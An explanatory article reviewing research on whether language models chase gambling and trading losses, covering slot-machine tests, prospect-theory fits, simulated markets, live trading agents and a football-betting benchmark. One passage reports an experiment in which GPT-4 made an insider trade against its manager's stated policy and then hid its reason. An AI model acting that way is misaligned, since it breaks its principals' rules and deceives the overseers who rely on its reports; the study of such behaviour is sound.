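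## Are the models repeating human habits?

One possible explanation is that models chase losses because people do, or because people write about doing it. A language model is trained to predict the next word in human writing, which includes many stories about gamblers, so it has to learn what losing gamblers tend to do next. A prompt that places the model in a casino after four straight losses resembles the middle of one of these stories, and the likely continuation is another bet.

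The models' replies fit this view, since they mention recovering losses and cold streaks, as a gambler's might. Models also show many other human biases. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) gave 20 models 30,000 tests covering 30 biases and found each bias in at least some of the models. The researchers suggest that models can pick up biases from text written by people and from later training, in which people write instructions and rate a model's answers. Inheriting human habits would also explain why wording matters so much, because the prompt may determine what kind of person the model imitates.

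But the theory that models imitate people doesn't predict much if each result can be explained by imitation of a different person. Finding each bias in at least one of 20 models is also weak evidence, and a choice that looks human can have another cause. In *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three models picked the first option in 77 to 79% of opinion questions, against 37% expected by chance. Huang and colleagues classify this as a bias that comes from how developers train models. If a gambling prompt lists the bet before the option to stop, the same habit would keep a model betting after both losses and wins. One of the three models, GPT-4o-mini, also played the slot machine in Lee and colleagues' study.

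Better evidence would be a match on a detail that an unrelated cause is unlikely to reproduce, such as a situation where people reverse their usual behaviour. The comparison also has to be with a specific group of people, because gamblers differ greatly.

### What gamblers do after losing

The average casino customer is a poor example of loss chasing. Chen, Doekemeijer and colleagues (2022), in *Winning and losing in online gambling*, analysed 10.4 million rounds by 2,713 players of an online dice game. They compared how often players quit after a win or a loss with how often the same players quit overall. The more involved players were 1.24 times as likely as usual to quit after a loss and 0.17 times as likely after a win. The less involved players showed nearly the same pattern. Part of the gap arises because players can run out of money only after a loss.

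Players changed their stake in fewer than 2% of rounds. On average they raised it by about half a euro cent after a win and left it almost unchanged after a loss. The only sign of loss chasing was that players started placing their dice sooner after losing, and this measure of speed doesn't apply to models.

Zhang and colleagues found that gamblers also return later after larger losses, but the delay is modest. Among the 15,544 people in their online casino records, slot-machine players took 8.6% longer to return for each standard deviation by which a loss exceeded their personal average. They returned 6.7% sooner for an equally unusual win. Roulette players were the exception, returning about 5% sooner after larger losses. Some of the gamblers who returned later may have been waiting for payday rather than being cautious. The result of the session, the type of game and the timing together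 explained only 5% of the variation in return times.

Laboratory studies don't show a general habit of loss chasing in people either. According to *Chasing among older-aged gamblers*, most studies of whether people keep gambling found that earlier wins and losses made no difference. In *Dynamic risk preferences under realized and paper outcomes* (2019), people took less risk after a loss and more after a gain. However, they mostly chose gambles with a small chance of a large loss, whereas a slot machine offers a small chance of a large win.

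The clearest contrary evidence comes from *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice* (Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues, 2021), which used brokerage records and two experiments to compare people's plans with their actions. People planned to keep taking risks after gains and to stop after losses, but then did the opposite. Researchers could test models for the same gap by having a model write down, before its first bet, when it will stop, and then checking whether it breaks the plan in the same direction as people.

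Among the models in the 2025 version of the slot-machine study, GPT-4o-mini comes closest to the average casino customer, because it chased wins more than losses. LLaMA was quite different. When it could choose a new stake every round, it always bet again after a first loss. Some problem gamblers may play like that, but neither set of casino records includes gambling diagnoses, so they can't show whether LLaMA resembles problem gamblers.

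### Losses on paper and losses that are settled

The realization effect offers a sharper test because it predicts opposite reactions to losses of the same size. A gambler whose balance has dropped from $100 to $55 during a session has a paper loss of $45. The loss is settled, or realized, when the gambler pays the $45 to the house and the session ends. The economist Alex Imas proposed in 2016 that people take more risk after a paper loss and less after a settled one. *Clean Slate* describes four experiments in which he found that paper losses led to chasing.

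The usual explanation for loss chasing in people is that they keep mental accounts. While an account is open, the gambler considers the next bet together with the loss so far, so a win could cancel that loss. Settling the loss closes the account, and the gambler then judges the next bet on its own.

There is some support from a real casino. *The effect of paper outcomes versus realized outcomes on subsequent risk-taking* (Flepp, Meier and Franck, 2021) found that slot-machine players took more risk during a visit after both paper losses and paper gains. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary of the study, losses above about $188 led players to bet less once they had left the casino and returned. The rise within a visit conflicts with the online dice game, where stakes hardly moved after a loss, so even a comparison with real gamblers depends on which game they played.

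In the slot-machine study, the balance is a running total within one session, so a loss is a paper loss. A model with the human habit should chase it, but should become more cautious if the program settles the loss and opens a new session with the remaining $55. Earlier research found this effect only for gambles with positive skew, meaning a smaller chance of a larger gain. The slot machine has positive skew because it offers a 30% chance of winning twice the stake, but the low-variance gamble in the investment game has two equally likely outcomes and therefore no skew.

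Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, tested the effect in 25 models. They wrote short scenarios covering 11 combinations of the amount won or lost and whether that result was settled or only on paper. Each model replied with a wager for the next session, from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs, and a preferred level of slot-machine risk, from 1 to 5. The cleaned data contain 54,450 replies, 53,547 with a usable wager.

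The models' reactions to the scenarios did not match what the human research predicts. The models wagered more after a large paper loss than after breaking even on paper, and less after a small one, while a medium loss made no clear difference. They also wagered more after larger settled losses than after small ones, although the research predicts that people become more careful after settled losses. Large and extreme settled losses also raised the models' preferred level of risk.

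Walsh and Barkett compared paper results with a break-even account, and settled results with a small settled loss. Neither comparison directly tests a paper loss against a settled loss of the same size, which is the contrast the theory is about. Pooling 25 models could also hide a few that react as people do. Still, the pooled replies show no sign that settling a large loss makes models cautious.

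A large amount in the prompt may pull the wager up, as an arbitrary number can pull up an estimate, but this can't fully explain the results because paper gains lowered the wager. The models may also have learned the popular image of a gambler, who bets more the more he has lost, whether or not he has settled his losses. In that case the habit would still come from people, but from what they write about gamblers rather than from how most gamblers behave. Asking the same models to predict the wagers of a typical casino customer would help test this. If a model's own wagers match its predictions even where those predictions are wrong about people, it is probably following the popular image.

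Even if the models had shown the realization effect, that would not have established whether they repeat human habits. The effect has been in the academic literature since 2016, so a model could reproduce it by recognising the experiment.

### Does the model use the distinction?

A model might fail the test because it can't distinguish a paper loss from a settled one. Walsh and Barkett tested this possibility in Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight Google model. They used 756 pairs of prompts that contrasted an open account with a closed one, in settings such as casinos, budgets and expense claims. They recorded the numbers the model computed for each prompt at layer 18, an intermediate stage, and subtracted the average for open accounts from the average for closed ones. The difference gives a direction in the model's internal activity, and a new prompt's score is how far its activity lies along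 that direction.

The direction worked on prompts that were not used to build it. The closed-account prompt scored higher than its partner in 91% of 756 new pairs, and in 81% of the 324 pairs that asked for a wager or an investment decision. Gemma's internal activity therefore carries information about whether an account is open or closed.

Walsh and Barkett then tested whether changing that activity changes the bets, a technique called steering. They added the direction to the model's activity at several strengths while it answered 648 prompts. If Gemma bases its wagers on the distinction, pushing towards "closed" and pushing towards "open" should move them in opposite directions. Instead, the median change was zero at every strength, and the average wager rose by 7 to 15 francs whichever way they pushed. Pairs with a larger internal difference didn't have a larger difference in wagers either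 (the correlation was 0.07).

This is weaker evidence than it seems that the distinction has no influence on betting, because the steering may have been too weak to affect a wager. As a check, Walsh and Barkett asked Gemma to label each scenario as paper or realized. Steering it strongly towards "closed" raised the share it labelled realized only from 14% to 20%. The check had its own faults, including an instruction that appeared twice in some prompts. Across all steering strengths, including none, Gemma labelled only 17% of the closed accounts correctly, so it may carry the information internally but be unable to use it even when asked.

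The direction may also capture something broader than gambling losses, such as whether something is finished or unfinished. But the experiment does show that finding a human-like distinction inside a model isn't enough to explain the model's bets.

### Money already spent

People sometimes put more money into a failing project because of what they have already spent on it. Management researchers call this escalation of commitment, and economists call a similar tendency the sunk-cost fallacy. Escalation differs from loss chasing because the investor may want to justify the earlier decision more than to win the money back. In both cases, past losses influence a choice that should depend only on future outcomes.

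Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, tested o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, on an adapted version of a classic business task. In the task, an executive funds one of two divisions, sees how it performs for five years and then divides another $20 million between them. When people did the task, they gave the most to a failing division when they had chosen it themselves.

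| o4-mini's situation | Result |
|---|---|
| It chose the division, which then declined | $4.65 million of $20 million to that division |
| A predecessor chose the division, which then declined | $5.18 million |
| It chose the division, which then improved | $14.41 million |
| A predecessor chose the division, which then improved | $14.19 million |
| It advises an executive who wants to put more into a declining division | Support in 0 of 500 cases |
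| Two copies decide about a declining division, one in charge and one advising | Escalation in 46.2% of cases |
| Two copies decide about a declining division as equals | Escalation in 99.2% of cases |
| It plays an executive with a personal stake in a declining division | 69% of $50 million to that division, on average |

Acting alone, o4-mini moved money away from the failing division, and did so slightly more when it had made the original choice itself, which is the reverse of the human pattern. The task gives it good reason to cut the funding, since five years of decline are evidence about future earnings. The result doesn't show how o4-mini would bet on a slot machine, where past losses don't help predict the next spin.

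The 99.2% figure would be striking if correct, but the published numbers conflict. Barkett and colleagues report average shares of 0.462 and 0.992 for one of the divisions in the two-copy conditions, identical to the escalation rates. These shares imply an overall average of about 0.73, but the paper reports 0.487. Someone needs to recount the allocations before anyone relies on the comparison.

The prompt for the final row describes an executive who has backed the failing division for over two decades, is going through a divorce, has a child's college tuition to pay and holds stock options tied to that division. Such an executive could gain personally by funding the division. There is no version of the prompt without these pressures, so the 69% can't be attributed to past investment. o4-mini may simply have been playing the role it was given.

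Broader tests of bias add little evidence about sunk costs. Huang and colleagues used the tests from Malberg and colleagues for a group of judgment biases, including sunk cost, anchoring, neglect of base rates and a preference for the status quo. The trigger for a bias shifted the average answer by 4.3 percentage points in GPT-4o-mini, 7.7 in Llama-3.3-70B and 2.7 in Qwen2.5-72B. These shifts are modest, but they average over several biases that could shift answers in different directions, so they might hide a large sunk-cost effect. Prompts meant to reduce these biases made the answers slightly less accurate.

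### Judging a result by what it is compared with

Older research found a human-like pattern in how models learn from rewards in bandit tasks, where a player repeatedly chooses between slot machines and learns from the payouts which one is better. People tend to remember how a machine's payouts compared with those of the machine next to it, instead of how much it paid.

Suppose machine B pays $20 and always appears next to one that pays $15, while machine C pays $30 and always appears next to one that pays $36. Someone who has learned only that B is the better machine in its pair and C the worse one in its pair will choose B over C when the two appear together, and give up $10.

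Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024), in *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, ran five such tasks on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mixtral. They modelled the value of each payout as a mixture:

value = (1 − ω) × absolute value + ω × relative value.

The absolute value scales a payout from 0 to 1 against everything the player has seen, and the relative value scales it against the current pair only. In the example, B has an absolute value of (20 − 15)/(36 − 15) = 0.24 and a relative value of 1. C has an absolute value of 0.71 and a relative value of 0. A player with ω above about 0.32 will wrongly prefer B.

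The models made this kind of mistake, especially when the prompt stated which machine had paid more each round. With that statement, they picked the machine with the higher relative value 83% of the time, compared with 70% without it. Accuracy on the original pairs rose from 75% to 82%, but accuracy on all pairings in the final test fell from 77% to 73%. With neutral wording, the bias was clear in only two of the five tasks.

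Hayes and colleagues also found preliminary signs of relative values inside a model that had only learned to predict text. This is some of the best evidence for inheritance, because it suggests that these values arise before the tuning that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. It doesn't prove that the model copied people, because ranking the machines within each pair is an efficient way to learn the original choices, and a learner could arrive at the same shortcut by itself.

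All four models are now old. Ho and colleagues used newer ones in their 2026 card-game experiment, but they tested moods, not relative values. The link to loss chasing is also loose, because the player in a bandit task compares a payout with what a neighbouring machine paid, while a loss chaser compares the current balance with an earlier one.

### Fitting a human theory to a model

Prospect theory deals with that second kind of comparison, and researchers have tried to measure its parameters in models. In the usual form, a gain of x dollars has the value x^σ and a loss of x dollars has the value −λx^σ. The parameter λ measures loss aversion, so with λ = 2 a loss weighs twice as much as an equal gain. When σ is below 1, each further dollar matters less than the one before. A third parameter, γ, turns a probability p into a decision weight:

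w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

In *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) had seven models choose between lotteries in 35 pairs, presenting each pair to each model 256 times. Prospect theory fit the choices of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B too poorly for their parameters to be meaningful. The table shows the results for the other five models next to those from an earlier study of people in Vietnam. The last column, calculated from the fitted parameters, gives the smallest gain that would make a 50-50 bet acceptable when the possible loss is $100.

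| Group or model | Loss aversion (λ) | Gain needed to risk losing $100 |
|---|---|---|
| People in Vietnam | 2.63 | $423 |
| GPT-5-mini | 4.00 | about $2,220 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 1.50 | $227 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.21 | $138 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.57 | $35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.01 | less than 1 cent |

If the models had simply absorbed human loss aversion from text, their λ values should be much closer together. The most extreme values are hard to take literally because 0.01 lies at the edge of the range Wang and colleagues allowed, and 4.00 probably does too. The models also had to answer without calculating expected values, so the figures describe quick choices.

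The parameters also changed with the wording. Wang and colleagues replaced the numerical probabilities with phrases such as "highly likely", after measuring what probability each model attached to each phrase, so the odds stayed roughly the same. Loss aversion and the weighting of probabilities still shifted in most models. The larger models were more stable, but their parameters still varied.

Even a reliable value of λ would say little about loss chasing. Take the player with $55 who can stake $22.50 and end up with either $100 or $32.50. If the player measures everything from the original $100, stopping is a sure loss of $45 and betting is a 70% chance of losing $67.50. The player bets if

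w(0.7) × 67.5^σ < 45^σ.

The loss-aversion parameter cancels out because both options involve only losses. Gemini's fitted values (σ = 0.495, γ = 0.814) give about 5.2 on the left and 6.6 on the right, so the theory predicts a bet.

Now suppose the player measures from the current $55. The bet offers a 30% chance of gaining $45 and a 70% chance of losing $22.50, and its value is

w(0.3) × 45^σ − λ × w(0.7) × 22.5^σ ≈ 2.1 − 4.5 = −2.4.

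Stopping has a value of zero, so the theory now predicts that the same player will stop. The human values from Vietnam also predict a bet from the first reference point and a stop from the second. Whether a model chases losses depends on which balance it treats as the starting point, and single lotteries can't show which one it uses.

### The comparisons that are missing

None of these studies compares the base and tuned versions of one model on the same series of bets. A base model has only learned to predict text, while the tuned version has also been trained to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. If the base model already chases losses, the habit probably comes from the text it was trained on. If chasing appears only after tuning, the later training either created the habit or made an existing tendency show. The habit could also come from the text and be strengthened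 by tuning, since Huang and colleagues cite earlier work which found that instruction tuning amplifies certain biases.

A base model may not answer questions, so researchers could compare the two versions by giving each an unfinished record of a slot-machine session and measuring the probability it assigns to each possible next stake. They could also describe the player as a gambler in some records and as a computer program in others. A model that chases losses only when the player is a gambler would be predicting how a gambler behaves rather than having the habit itself.

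The other missing experiment would have people and models play the same game. *Humans Are More Diverse* did this with a game about AI races, but the gambling studies mostly compare models with people who faced different odds, stakes and rules. In Lee and colleagues' game, each person would read the same text as the model, start with the same $100 and play once. A few hundred players would be enough to estimate a bankruptcy rate. Some should play for real money and others for imaginary dollars, because a model has nothing of its own to lose, and people in that position may also keep betting.

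## Do trading agents take more risk after losses?

A trader who does nothing after a loss still owns the losing asset, so the money stays at risk, while doing nothing at a slot machine ends the betting. Trading agents can therefore respond to a loss in ways that a slot machine doesn't allow, and a study that records only whether they sell will miss some of these responses.

Suppose an agent has $2,000 in cash and 40 shares of company A, which it bought at $50 each. The share price falls to $40, which reduces the portfolio from $4,000 to $3,600. The table shows four possible next entries in the agent's trade log. B is a share whose price moves twice as much as A's. The last column gives the further loss if A then falls another 10% and B falls 20%. Before the price fell to $40, a 10% fall in A would have cost the agent 5% of its portfolio.

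| Next entry in the log | Money in shares | Share of portfolio | Loss in a further fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No order | $1,600 | 44% | 4.4% |
| Buys 5 shares of A | $1,800 | 50% | 5.0% |
| Buys 25 shares of A | $2,600 | 72% | 7.2% |
| Sells all 40 shares of A, buys $1,600 of B | $1,600 | 44% | 8.9% |

An agent with a losing position keeps holding it if it places no order. This is the closest trading equivalent of persistence, and it adds no risk. Holding losers is also not enough to show the disposition effect, which is a difference in how readily an agent sells winners and losers.

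The agent that buys five shares has put half of its money back into A, the same share as at the start. Its log shows a purchase after a loss, but like the Kelly bettor it is only keeping its risk constant. The agent that buys 25 shares is adding to its loser, which does resemble escalation. (It also resembles escalation of commitment, if the agent wants to justify its first purchase.)

The agent that moves into B takes the most risk, but a study of the disposition effect would count its prompt sale of A at a loss as discipline. To detect escalation, researchers need to measure the risk of the whole portfolio before and after each loss.

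### Selling winners in a simulated market

*Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026), the largest of the simulated-market studies, tests for the disposition effect. In each market, either 20 copies of one model or 12 copies each of two models traded a single stock for 20 periods. The 14 models tested were all from 2025 or earlier and included GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. Each agent started with 100 units of cash and four shares, and could not borrow or sell shares it didn't own.

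The share has a known fundamental value of 14 in every period. Cash earns 5% per period, and a share pays 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability, or 0.7 on average. After the last period, the program buys back every share for 14. A share held through that period is therefore worth 14.70 on average, the same as 14 in cash plus interest. The same calculation works for every earlier period.

Ouyang and Sui found that agents were 5.0 percentage points more likely to be net sellers when the latest price was above their average purchase price than at other times, or 3.9 points after an adjustment for differences between rounds and simulations. An agent might sell at a gain only because it expects the price to fall, so Ouyang and Sui also controlled for the agents' own price forecasts. The difference shrank to 1.6 points without the adjustment for rounds and simulations and 3.3 points with it, but remained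 statistically significant in both cases.

The effect is small, and an agent that ignored its purchase price could produce it. Ouyang and Sui treat the four starting shares as if the agent had bought them at 14, the fundamental value. For an agent that hasn't bought more shares, a "gain" is therefore any price above 14, which is also when it should sell. At a price of 16, a seller earns 0.80 in interest each period instead of an average dividend of 0.70, and avoids holding a share that will end up worth 14. At a price of 12, the agent should keep its shares or buy more.

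Controlling for forecasts doesn't fully solve this problem. An agent can forecast that the price will stay at 16 and still sell because the share is worth only 14. A better test would compare agents that face the same price in the same round but paid different amounts for their shares, ideally with purchase prices assigned at random by the experimenter.

The comparison also groups agents whose shares are at exactly their purchase price with agents that have lost money, so it isn't strictly between gains and losses. Shares may often be at their purchase price because the program rounds prices down to whole numbers. Ouyang and Sui write that the bias persists across all their models, but the estimate pools the models, so it can't show that each one has the bias.

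These figures also don't show whether agents add to losing positions, because holding and buying more both count as not selling. Another of Ouyang and Sui's results suggests that agents may be reluctant to add. The agents expected recent price changes to continue. In the fully adjusted regression, a 10% fall in the latest period lowered an agent's forecast of the return over the next ten periods by about four percentage points, and agents with lower forecasts were less likely to buy. An agent that has just lost money on its shares therefore tends to expect further losses, which is a reason to buy less. It should likewise buy more after a rise, which looks more like win chasing.

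### Why the market price can look rational

An earlier experiment with almost the same share seems to contradict the idea that trading agents are biased. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) ran 30-period markets with six older models and compared them with 19 markets of human traders. Most of the models kept the price close to 14 and formed small bubbles or none, while the human markets formed large ones.

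Both studies report the average squared distance between the price and 14. The table shows the square root of that average, which gives a typical distance in units of cash.

| Traders | Henning and colleagues | Ouyang and Sui |
|---|---|---|
| People | 20.7 | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 5.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | not tested | 10.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | not tested | 10.7 |
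| Llama 3.3 70B | not tested | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | not tested | 0.03 |

The two studies' results are more similar than their summaries suggest. Several of Ouyang and Sui's models also traded at almost exactly 14, and even the worst model markets were only about half as far from 14 as the human markets.

Agents can also show a disposition effect while the price stays at a sensible level, near 14. If they sell more readily when the price is above what they paid, they will often sell when it is above 14, and those sales push it back down. A bubble forms only if agents keep buying as the price rises, so it is better evidence of how they respond to gains than of how they respond to losses.

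A tendency to chase losses can go unnoticed in a calm market. In the DeepSeek V3 markets, the price hardly ever left 14, so the agents had almost no trading losses to chase. The results show that DeepSeek V3 could work out what the share was worth, but they don't show what it would do after a bad trade.

One remaining disagreement is that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strayed five to six times as far from 14 in Ouyang and Sui's markets as in the earlier ones. In the prompt they print, Ouyang and Sui tell the models that a share is worth exactly 14 at all times, so ignorance of the value can't explain the gap. The length of the game and other parts of the prompt also differed, which might explain it, as might chance. When Henning and colleagues mixed all six models in one market, prices stayed near 14 in two of three runs and formed a clear bubble in the third.

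### Agents told how to react to losses

In *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing what agents do after losing. They simulated trading in five American stocks through 2024, using real prices and four models, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-Chat. Each simulation had 32 agents, half of which began as technical traders, who use price patterns, and half as fundamental traders, who use company accounts. Every ten trading days, an agent saw its recent profit or loss and decided whether to switch to the other style.

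Li and colleagues found that loss-averse agents were more likely to stick with a style after poor results, but the prompt had made those agents loss-averse. Sixteen of the 32 agents received a profile that included the line "Hold or even add to losers" and advised them to postpone major switches after losses. The other sixteen received a profile that advised them to cut losers decisively and ignore the purchase price. The difference between the groups shows that the models followed instructions about losses, and it would appear even if a model had no loss-averse tendency of its own.

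The size of the difference is also hard to interpret. Li and colleagues gave an agent points when its return fell from one ten-day block to the next and it kept its style. An agent whose return fell from 5% to 2% scored three points despite making money in both blocks, while one whose return rose from −5% to −2% scored nothing despite losing money in both. The score also grows with the size of the agent's positions, because putting twice as much money in the same shares makes returns rise and fall twice as far. The loss-averse group could therefore have scored higher partly because it held more shares, as its profile encouraged.

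For GPT-4o-mini, a randomly chosen loss-averse agent had an 84% chance of scoring higher than one from the other group. The chance was 76% to 79% for the other three models. It was 78% in a conventional simulation, whose agents follow fixed rules and have no psychology.

Li and colleagues also ran GPT-4o-mini without any profiles, and the chance dropped to 52%, about even. This shows that the scoring method doesn't create a difference by itself. It isn't evidence that the model has no bias of its own, because they divided those agents into two groups at random, and the groups should have had similar scores whether every agent chased losses or none did.

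Instructions do not always work, either. Li and colleagues also instructed agents to have three other traits, such as following the majority. One had a clear effect only in Qwen, another only in GPT-4o-mini, and the third in none of the models.

The same caution applies when the prompt asks for good judgment. In *Large Language Models as Calibrated Measurement Instruments for Behavioral Parameters*, Yee and Koh (2026) gave four models six investor profiles, from rational to loss-averse, and measured eight biases. They conclude that models are naturally more rational than people, but their baseline is the rational profile, which describes an analytical investor who decides by expected value. Low bias under that profile shows that models can act as rational investors when asked, as they can act as biased ones under other profiles.

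In single gambles, the loss-averse profile raised the loss-aversion parameter from 1.12 to 3.00, above the human benchmark of 2.25. The disposition effect rose only from 0.06 to 0.21, well below the human benchmark of 1.60. An agent can therefore weigh losses heavily when it considers a new gamble without being much more reluctant to sell a losing investment.

The published disposition figures don't support a simple reading in which models start near zero and people are much further along the same scale. Researchers usually compare the share of paper gains that an investor sells with the share of paper losses. If Yee and Koh divided the first share by the second, 1 would mean no bias, and 0.06 would mean that the models were far more willing to sell losers than winners. If they subtracted one share from the other, zero would mean no bias, but the human value could not exceed 1.

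"Loss-averse" can also mean opposite things in different prompts. Li and colleagues use it to mean holding losing investments or buying more of them, while Yee and Koh use it to mean protecting capital. Ouyang and Sui also tried an instruction to amplify loss aversion, and the average price seems to have fallen from 16.96 to 14.09, almost exactly the fundamental value. Their agents apparently became less willing to overpay. A developer who adds "be averse to losses" to a trading prompt could get an agent that avoids risk or one that refuses to sell, depending on the rest of the prompt.

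### Buying more without a loss-averse profile

The best evidence that agents buy more of a losing stock comes from models that had no such profile. In *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models*, Hashimoto, Takayanagi and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and two small open-weight models a portfolio of 30,000 in cash and ten shares bought at 300 each. The share price had since risen or fallen, and the model had to place one order. They repeated each situation 100 times.

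When the shares had a paper loss and the price was at a new low, GPT-4o bought in 90 trials and sold in 10. When they had a paper gain and the price was at a new high, it bought in 3 and sold in 97. Each of the three models bought in 65 to 93 of 100 trials with a loss and sold in at least 84 of 100 with a gain.

The prompt did not include an instruction to be loss-averse, so the models weren't simply obeying an instruction to chase losses. It did include instructions to "Behave as an investor" and to explain their emotion in as much detail as possible. A model imitating a human investor might therefore reproduce familiar human behaviour, including a reluctance to sell at a loss.

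Price changes alone may also explain the choices. Every share with a paper loss had fallen in price, and every share with a paper gain had risen. A model that followed a rule of buying low and selling high would produce the same results even if it had owned no shares before. Researchers could separate the effect of a loss from that of a price change by fixing the current price at 270, keeping the same past high and low, and telling the model that it had paid 300 in some trials and 240 in others.

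The answer format required the model to buy or sell, and the prompt asked it to avoid an order of zero, so some models that bought might have preferred to hold. The prompt also asked for a balanced portfolio, which gave the models another reason to buy after a loss, when shares made up less than a tenth of the portfolio. But shares were still a small part of the portfolio after a gain, when the models mostly sold, so the request for balance can't explain the whole pattern.

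The published counts record only the direction of each order, so they don't show how much risk the models added, even if the models did buy because of the loss. An agent with 30,000 in cash that buys one more share has hardly changed its risk. In the full market simulation, which used Llama 3.1 8B, Hashimoto and colleagues fixed the number of shares per order, so the agents couldn't place larger orders. These agents almost always kept between 11% and 48% of their money in shares. The experiment shows that models often choose to add to a losing position when they have to trade, but it can't show that they would keep adding until the money ran out.

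### Pressure from poor results

An older and better-known simulation concerns a different kind of risk, insider trading. In 2023, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn had GPT-4 trade shares for a company whose results were poor, and gave it a tip about a merger that was not yet public. GPT-4 often traded on the tip, although it had been told that management disapproved of insider trading, and then usually hid the reason from its manager. It did this less often when the researchers reduced the pressure on it.

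GPT-4 broke a rule here, but it didn't chase a loss in the gambling sense. Inside information made the trade more likely to succeed, so it may have been financially safer than an ordinary purchase. The risk was that someone would find out. The experiment is more like the meme market, where models chose harmful content more often when they had to reach a target.

It is also unclear whether the model was reacting to poor results or to people's demands for better ones. Researchers could separate these causes by showing the model the same losses without any complaints about them. They could then offer a legal but very risky trade alongside the insider tip. A model responding mainly to the losses might take either, while one responding to its manager might choose whichever would look better in a report.

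### Agents trading real money

By 2026, models were trading for real users as well as in simulations, so their losses could cost people money. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) describe two groups of agents that their own company operated. In February and March, 3,505 accounts traded memecoins, which are highly speculative cryptocurrency tokens. From June to August, another 500 to 599 agents traded perpetual futures, contracts that let a trader bet on an asset's price without owning it.

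Many of these agents let a profit turn into a loss. In 43.2% of positions, the price moved at least 3% in the agent's favour within 24 hours, but 49.3% of those positions, or about a fifth of all positions, still closed at a loss. Barton and colleagues calculate that simple preset exits would have improved the result by 0.39% per position.

This doesn't look like the disposition effect, because an agent that sold its winners too early would have taken the 3% profit. It could still be consistent with holding losers, if the agents kept their positions open after the profit disappeared, hoping it would return.

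Chance could also explain much of the pattern. An agent might close its positions at moments unrelated to profit, in a market with no trend. If a position is then 3% ahead and the price typically moves another 5% before the agent closes it, the position will end at a loss about 27% of the time. If the price typically moves 20%, this rises to about 44%, and trading fees would raise it further. Cryptocurrency prices can move that much, so the 49.3% may reflect agents closing positions with little regard for profit or loss, rather than a particular reaction to losing.

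Users also created or funded these agents, so their instructions may have affected when the agents sold. The percentages describe how positions ended, not how much an agent risked on its next trade. Researchers could use the trade records to compare the size of each agent's next position after a losing trade and after a winning one. They would measure size as a share of the account and adjust it for borrowing and price swings.

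Barton and colleagues also recorded 416 situations from live trading and presented each one to several leading models. They could not distinguish the models by the quality of their decisions, although some models chose much more consistently than others. Researchers could use this method to run the test suggested earlier for the slot machine, replaying each situation with the same prices, positions and account balance but changing whether the recent trades had won or lost.

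## Do stronger models chase losses over a long betting season?

The most detailed test of newer models is a simulated football season in which agents build their own forecasts and bet at real odds. All five models lost money on average, and three of them lost everything in at least one run. A few agents took more risk late in the season, but others cut their stakes after losing. The published results don't compare stakes after wins with stakes after losses, so it is unclear whether the agents chased losses. The results show that bad forecasts and broken staking code can ruin an agent even if it doesn't chase losses.

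### How the season works

*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026), from the London start-up General Reasoning, replayed the 2023–24 English Premier League football season. Each agent started with £220 and was told to maximise the long-term growth of its bankroll over 120 matchdays.

On each matchday the agent saw the fixtures and the bookmakers' final odds. It could bet on a home win, a draw, an away win, or more or fewer than 2.5 goals. The program then settled the bets, updated the balance and supplied the latest results and player statistics. The agent also had match records since 1993, player data since 2008, and a computer without internet access for writing and running code. A full season took 500 to 1,000 tool calls.

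The bookmakers' margin was about 5.3%, so a bettor who knows no more than the market loses about 5% of the money staked, half the loss rate of Lee and colleagues' slot machine. The agent had to bet at least once per matchday but could stake as little as a penny.

Two features of the design make impulsive chasing less likely than at the slot machine. Because the models may have memorized the 2023–24 results in training, Grady and colleagues told the agents to follow a rules-based strategy and warned that betting on intuition would lose them their whole bankroll. (GPT-5.4 did recall the score of the opening match in its reasoning, but still followed its forecasting model.) Many agents also used a script to calculate their stakes. A loss can then change how an agent bets only if the script responds to it, or if the agent edits or overrides the script.

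### Returns and ruin

Each model played the season five times.

| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Runs that lost everything | Average number of bets | Expert rubric score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0 | 115 | 22.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0 | 202 | 26.5% |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 1 | 221 | 17.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 3 | 360 | 8.8% |
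| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 2 | 178 | 12.7% |

Press reports from April 2026 give different numbers because they describe a first release with three runs per model. The South Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun (2026), in *첨단 AI 모델들이 프리미어리그 경기에 베팅했더니*, put GPT-5.4 at −13.6% and Gemini at −43.3%, with Opus in first place. Gemini's three original runs returned +33.7%, −63.6% and −100%. Two more runs lowered its average by 23 points, so both must have ended in bankruptcy. The added runs also changed which model ranked first. Because two runs can change the results this much, small differences in the table mean little. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Opus is not statistically significant.

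The rubric measures the quality of a strategy rather than its luck. Grady and colleagues wrote it with people who had worked at quantitative betting funds, and it awards up to 52 points for practices such as staking a fraction of the Kelly amount or treating newly promoted teams separately. About 8% of runs with 11 to 18 points went bankrupt, compared with about 55% of runs with 0 to 5 points. Part of that relationship is built in, because the rubric gives points for careful staking, which itself makes bankruptcy less likely.

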